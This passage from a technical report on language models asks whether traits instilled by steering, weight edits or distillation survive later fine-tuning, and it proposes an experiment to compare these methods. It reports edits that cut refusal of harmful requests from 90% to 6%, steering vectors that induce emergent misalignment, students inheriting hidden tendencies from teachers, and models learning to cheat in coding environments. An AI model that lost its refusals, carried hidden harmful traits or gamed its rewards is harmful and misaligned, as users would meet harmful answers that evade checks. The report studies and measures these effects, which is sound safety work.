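Further training can change the trait score for reasons unrelated to the trait's stability. If the new data happen to make any model more cheerful, the student will seem to have kept more of its trait than it has. The reference model should therefore go through the same further training. With s for the student's trait score and r for the reference model's, the share of the trait that survives is

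P = (s_after − r_after) / (s_before − r_before)

A value of 1 means the student has kept its whole lead over the reference model, and 0 means the lead is gone.

Glass and colleagues ran the main experiment in this area, using a simpler formula with r_before in both places. They tested direct edits, not distilled students. Their edits also differ from adding a constant vector, because they strengthen or weaken the weights' existing output along a chosen direction. They edited five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, in one version to refuse less and in the other to answer more briefly. They then trained all the weights further, using either SFT for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a public set of instructions and answers, or about 420 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the model's answers.

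The table gives the share of each edit's effect that survived, by their formula.

| Model | Less refusal, after SFT | Less refusal, after RLHF | Brevity, after SFT | Brevity, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
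| Mean | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

Editing lowered the average refusal rate on harmful test requests from 90% to 6%. SFT brought it back up to 61%, while RLHF left it at 7%. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the new data counteract the edit. They estimate that about one OpenOrca answer in a thousand is an explicit refusal, and SFT trains directly on those answers. The reward model also gives harmful answers low scores, but that signal is sparser. RLHF can reward only what the model writes, and the edited model almost never writes refusals.

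Glass and colleagues also trained some unedited models, so the corrected formula works for part of their data. The correction lowers average survival of the brevity edit after RLHF from 1.03 to 0.86, because RLHF made the unedited models briefer too. It raises average survival of the refusal edit after SFT from 0.31 to 0.38. The largest change is in SOLAR-10.7B, from −0.04 to 0.30. SFT raised the unedited SOLAR model's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, so the edited model's rate of 62% does not mean that SFT fully reversed the edit. They report no such control for brevity after SFT, where the models differ most. Training on OpenOrca may have shortened the Llama models' answers and lengthened SOLAR's regardless of the edit.

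The edit itself remained almost intact even where the behaviour came back. To measure this, Glass and colleagues compared how strongly the weights write along the edited direction d before the edit, after it and after further training:

recovery = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

The average was 0.4%. An earlier workshop abstract by Glass and colleagues, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* (2026), also reports a figure under 2% in every condition. Across 20 runs, recovery of the direction did not correlate significantly with recovery of the behaviour. Glass and colleagues suggest that training creates other mechanisms that produce the old behaviour, though they haven't identified any.

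The low recovery doesn't rule out a return of the original behaviour. Fine-tuning usually changes weights by a small fraction of their size, so it would rarely rebuild a component that an edit had largely removed, but small changes elsewhere can be enough to restore the behaviour. Similarly, a distilled student's activation alignment might stay high after further training while its answers lose the trait, so a developer should retest the answers directly.

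The gradient argument gives a rough prediction for distilled traits, because the training loss depends on the student's current probabilities, not on how the trait got into the weights. In the earlier example, the student learned to give a cheerful word a probability of 0.28. If only 5% of new training answers have the word in that position, as with the reference model's answers, the average push on its logit is −0.23, the reverse of the push that taught it. Every plainly worded answer pushes against cheerfulness, whereas only about one OpenOrca answer in a thousand pushed against the refusal edit. A cheerful student could therefore lose its trait quickly when trained on ordinary customer-service data, even though nobody chose the data to remove it.

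Mixing some of the old cheerful answers into the new data would help only a little. If they make up 10% of the answers to similar prompts, the word appears 0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 7.3% of the time, and training pulls the student towards that figure. A developer who still has the LoRA as a separate file might get better results by training the reference model alone on the new data and then adding the LoRA back. This avoids the opposing gradient, but the LoRA may work less well on the changed weights.

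Khursheed and colleagues studied the stability of character traits trained without steering. They taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution that included a liking for six cheeses and a preference for America. After further reinforcement learning, the liking for the cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often eroded. It eroded even in runs where the new training didn't reward breaking the constitution, and in runs that still rewarded following it. Both preferences went through the same training stages, so the training method alone doesn't determine how long a trait lasts. The study used one model, with a single training run for each version of the constitution.

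A trait may also disappear only where the new training opposes it. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating in coding environments, their character-trained models learned to cheat there. But on the single-turn writing tasks, these models cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same reinforcement learning. Similarly, a cheerful student fine-tuned on plain support tickets might lose its cheerfulness when answering support questions but keep it on other topics.

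Retraining on a student's own text is a gentler test, because the data still carry the trait. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed hidden traits down chains of students. In chains where the first student acquired the trait, the trait decayed only slowly.

### Traits that come along

A steering vector for one trait can also induce other traits that the developer doesn't think to test for. The most serious known case involves emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a steering vector can have the same effect.

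Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and took the average difference between its activations and the original model's on the same prompts. They then added this vector to the original model and gave it harmful requests unrelated to code. On one benchmark, the original model gave no coherent harmful answers, while the fine-tuned model gave them to 19.8% of requests and the steered model to 23.3%. In all six models tested and on both benchmarks, steering produced more of these answers than fine-tuning. The steered answers also contained less stray code, which could make them harder to spot.

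A coherence filter would not catch these answers, since Cao and colleagues counted only those with a coherence score above 50, the same cut-off that Heyman and Vandeputte used. The problem was worst at a moderate steering strength, where a developer would normally sample. The share of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at α = 1 to 37.4% at α = 2.5. It was zero at α = 5, but only because nearly all the text was incoherent. The exact shares depend heavily on the set-up. At α = 3, this series gives 12.8%, while the main comparison gives 23.3%.

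These results may not apply to every vector. Vectors that Cao and colleagues built from models fine-tuned on secure code produced no comparable rise in harmful answers, and a cheerfulness vector has no obvious link to insecure code. But Cao and colleagues also cite work in which vectors with harmless purposes, such as getting a model to follow an output format, made it easier to elicit harmful answers.

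Cao and colleagues didn't train a student on such a teacher, so it is unclear what one would inherit. Some of the side effect might be visible in the training answers, where a trait judge could remove it, but prompts about wine and trains would produce few harmful answers. A greater concern is that the student might inherit a tendency that no training answer shows, since Morgulis and Hewitt's students learned their teachers' vectors from number lists alone. The effect would probably be weaker than in the teacher, because students only partly learn the vector.

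The developer should therefore check the steered teacher for side effects before sampling from it. If the teacher complies with harmful requests more often than the reference model does, the developer should use a different vector or a lower strength.

Distillation and character training can also have side effects without any steering:

- *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that students in two model families refused more questions about politicians after the training meant to pass on a preference.
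- Two of the three versions of gpt-oss-20b that Khursheed and colleagues trained on a rule against causing harm took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original in a simulated agent test.
- Maiya and colleagues conclude that their training barely affects general ability, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving character. The other two models showed no such drop with that character.

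Maiya and colleagues offer a way to find side effects that a developer might not think to test for. They tell the model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice. A judge reads the answer and guesses which trait the model picked. After 25,000 such choices among about 150 words, each word gets a rating like a chess player's. Comparing the ratings before and after training shows which of these traits moved. For example, if "sycophantic" were on the list and rose along with "cheerful", that would warn the developer. The method only measures which traits a model picks when told to choose, so any trait that rises still needs a test on ordinary questions.

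### An experiment to compare the methods

These studies don't show whether distillation makes a trait last longer than the alternatives do. Glass and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their edited models with models that had acquired the same behaviour through training. A direct test would be to give one model the same trait in four ways, then give every version identical further training.

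| Version | During further training | When tested afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Reference model, instruction absent | Instruction restored |
| Steered | Reference model, vector off | Vector restored, once as it was and once recomputed |
| Distilled | Student, trait in the weights | No prompt or vector |
| Directly edited | Edited model, trait in the weights | No prompt or vector |
| Control | Reference model | No prompt or vector |

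The prompted, steered and control versions can share a single training run, so each new dataset requires only three runs. The vector stays off during the shared run so that the weights don't learn to counteract it. This gives prompts and vectors an advantage, since training on the new data never pushes against them. Comparing the student with the directly edited model is more informative, because training pushes against the trait in both. Glass and colleagues recommend steering at run time where possible, partly because a developer can recompute the vector after fine-tuning.

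All four versions should start with about the same trait score, well below 100, so that any loss of the trait lowers the score. The further training should use several mixtures of data. One would contain only text that can't express the trait, such as bare answers to arithmetic problems. The others would replace 0.1%, 1%, 10% or all of these answers with plain answers to everyday questions. Glass and colleagues didn't vary the amount of opposing data, so this would test their explanation directly.

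Each version would go through all four tests before and after the further training: unfamiliar prompts; contrary instructions and long conversations; survival of the trait; and side effects. The questions could start from *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours, with 1,000 test prompts for each. It would also be useful to include a student distilled from a prompted teacher, because Hadley and Gultepe found that students learn different things from the number lists of steered and prompted teachers.

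The experiment would need several students, since results vary with the random seed. If trait scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, five students per group give a standard error of 6.3 points for the difference between two groups. A gap of less than about 13 points could then easily be due to chance.

If the student and the edited model start with the same trait score and the student keeps more of the trait, distillation is more durable. If both lose it at the same rate, a developer can choose between them based on coherence and ease of serving, and should plan to distil again after any substantial fine-tuning.
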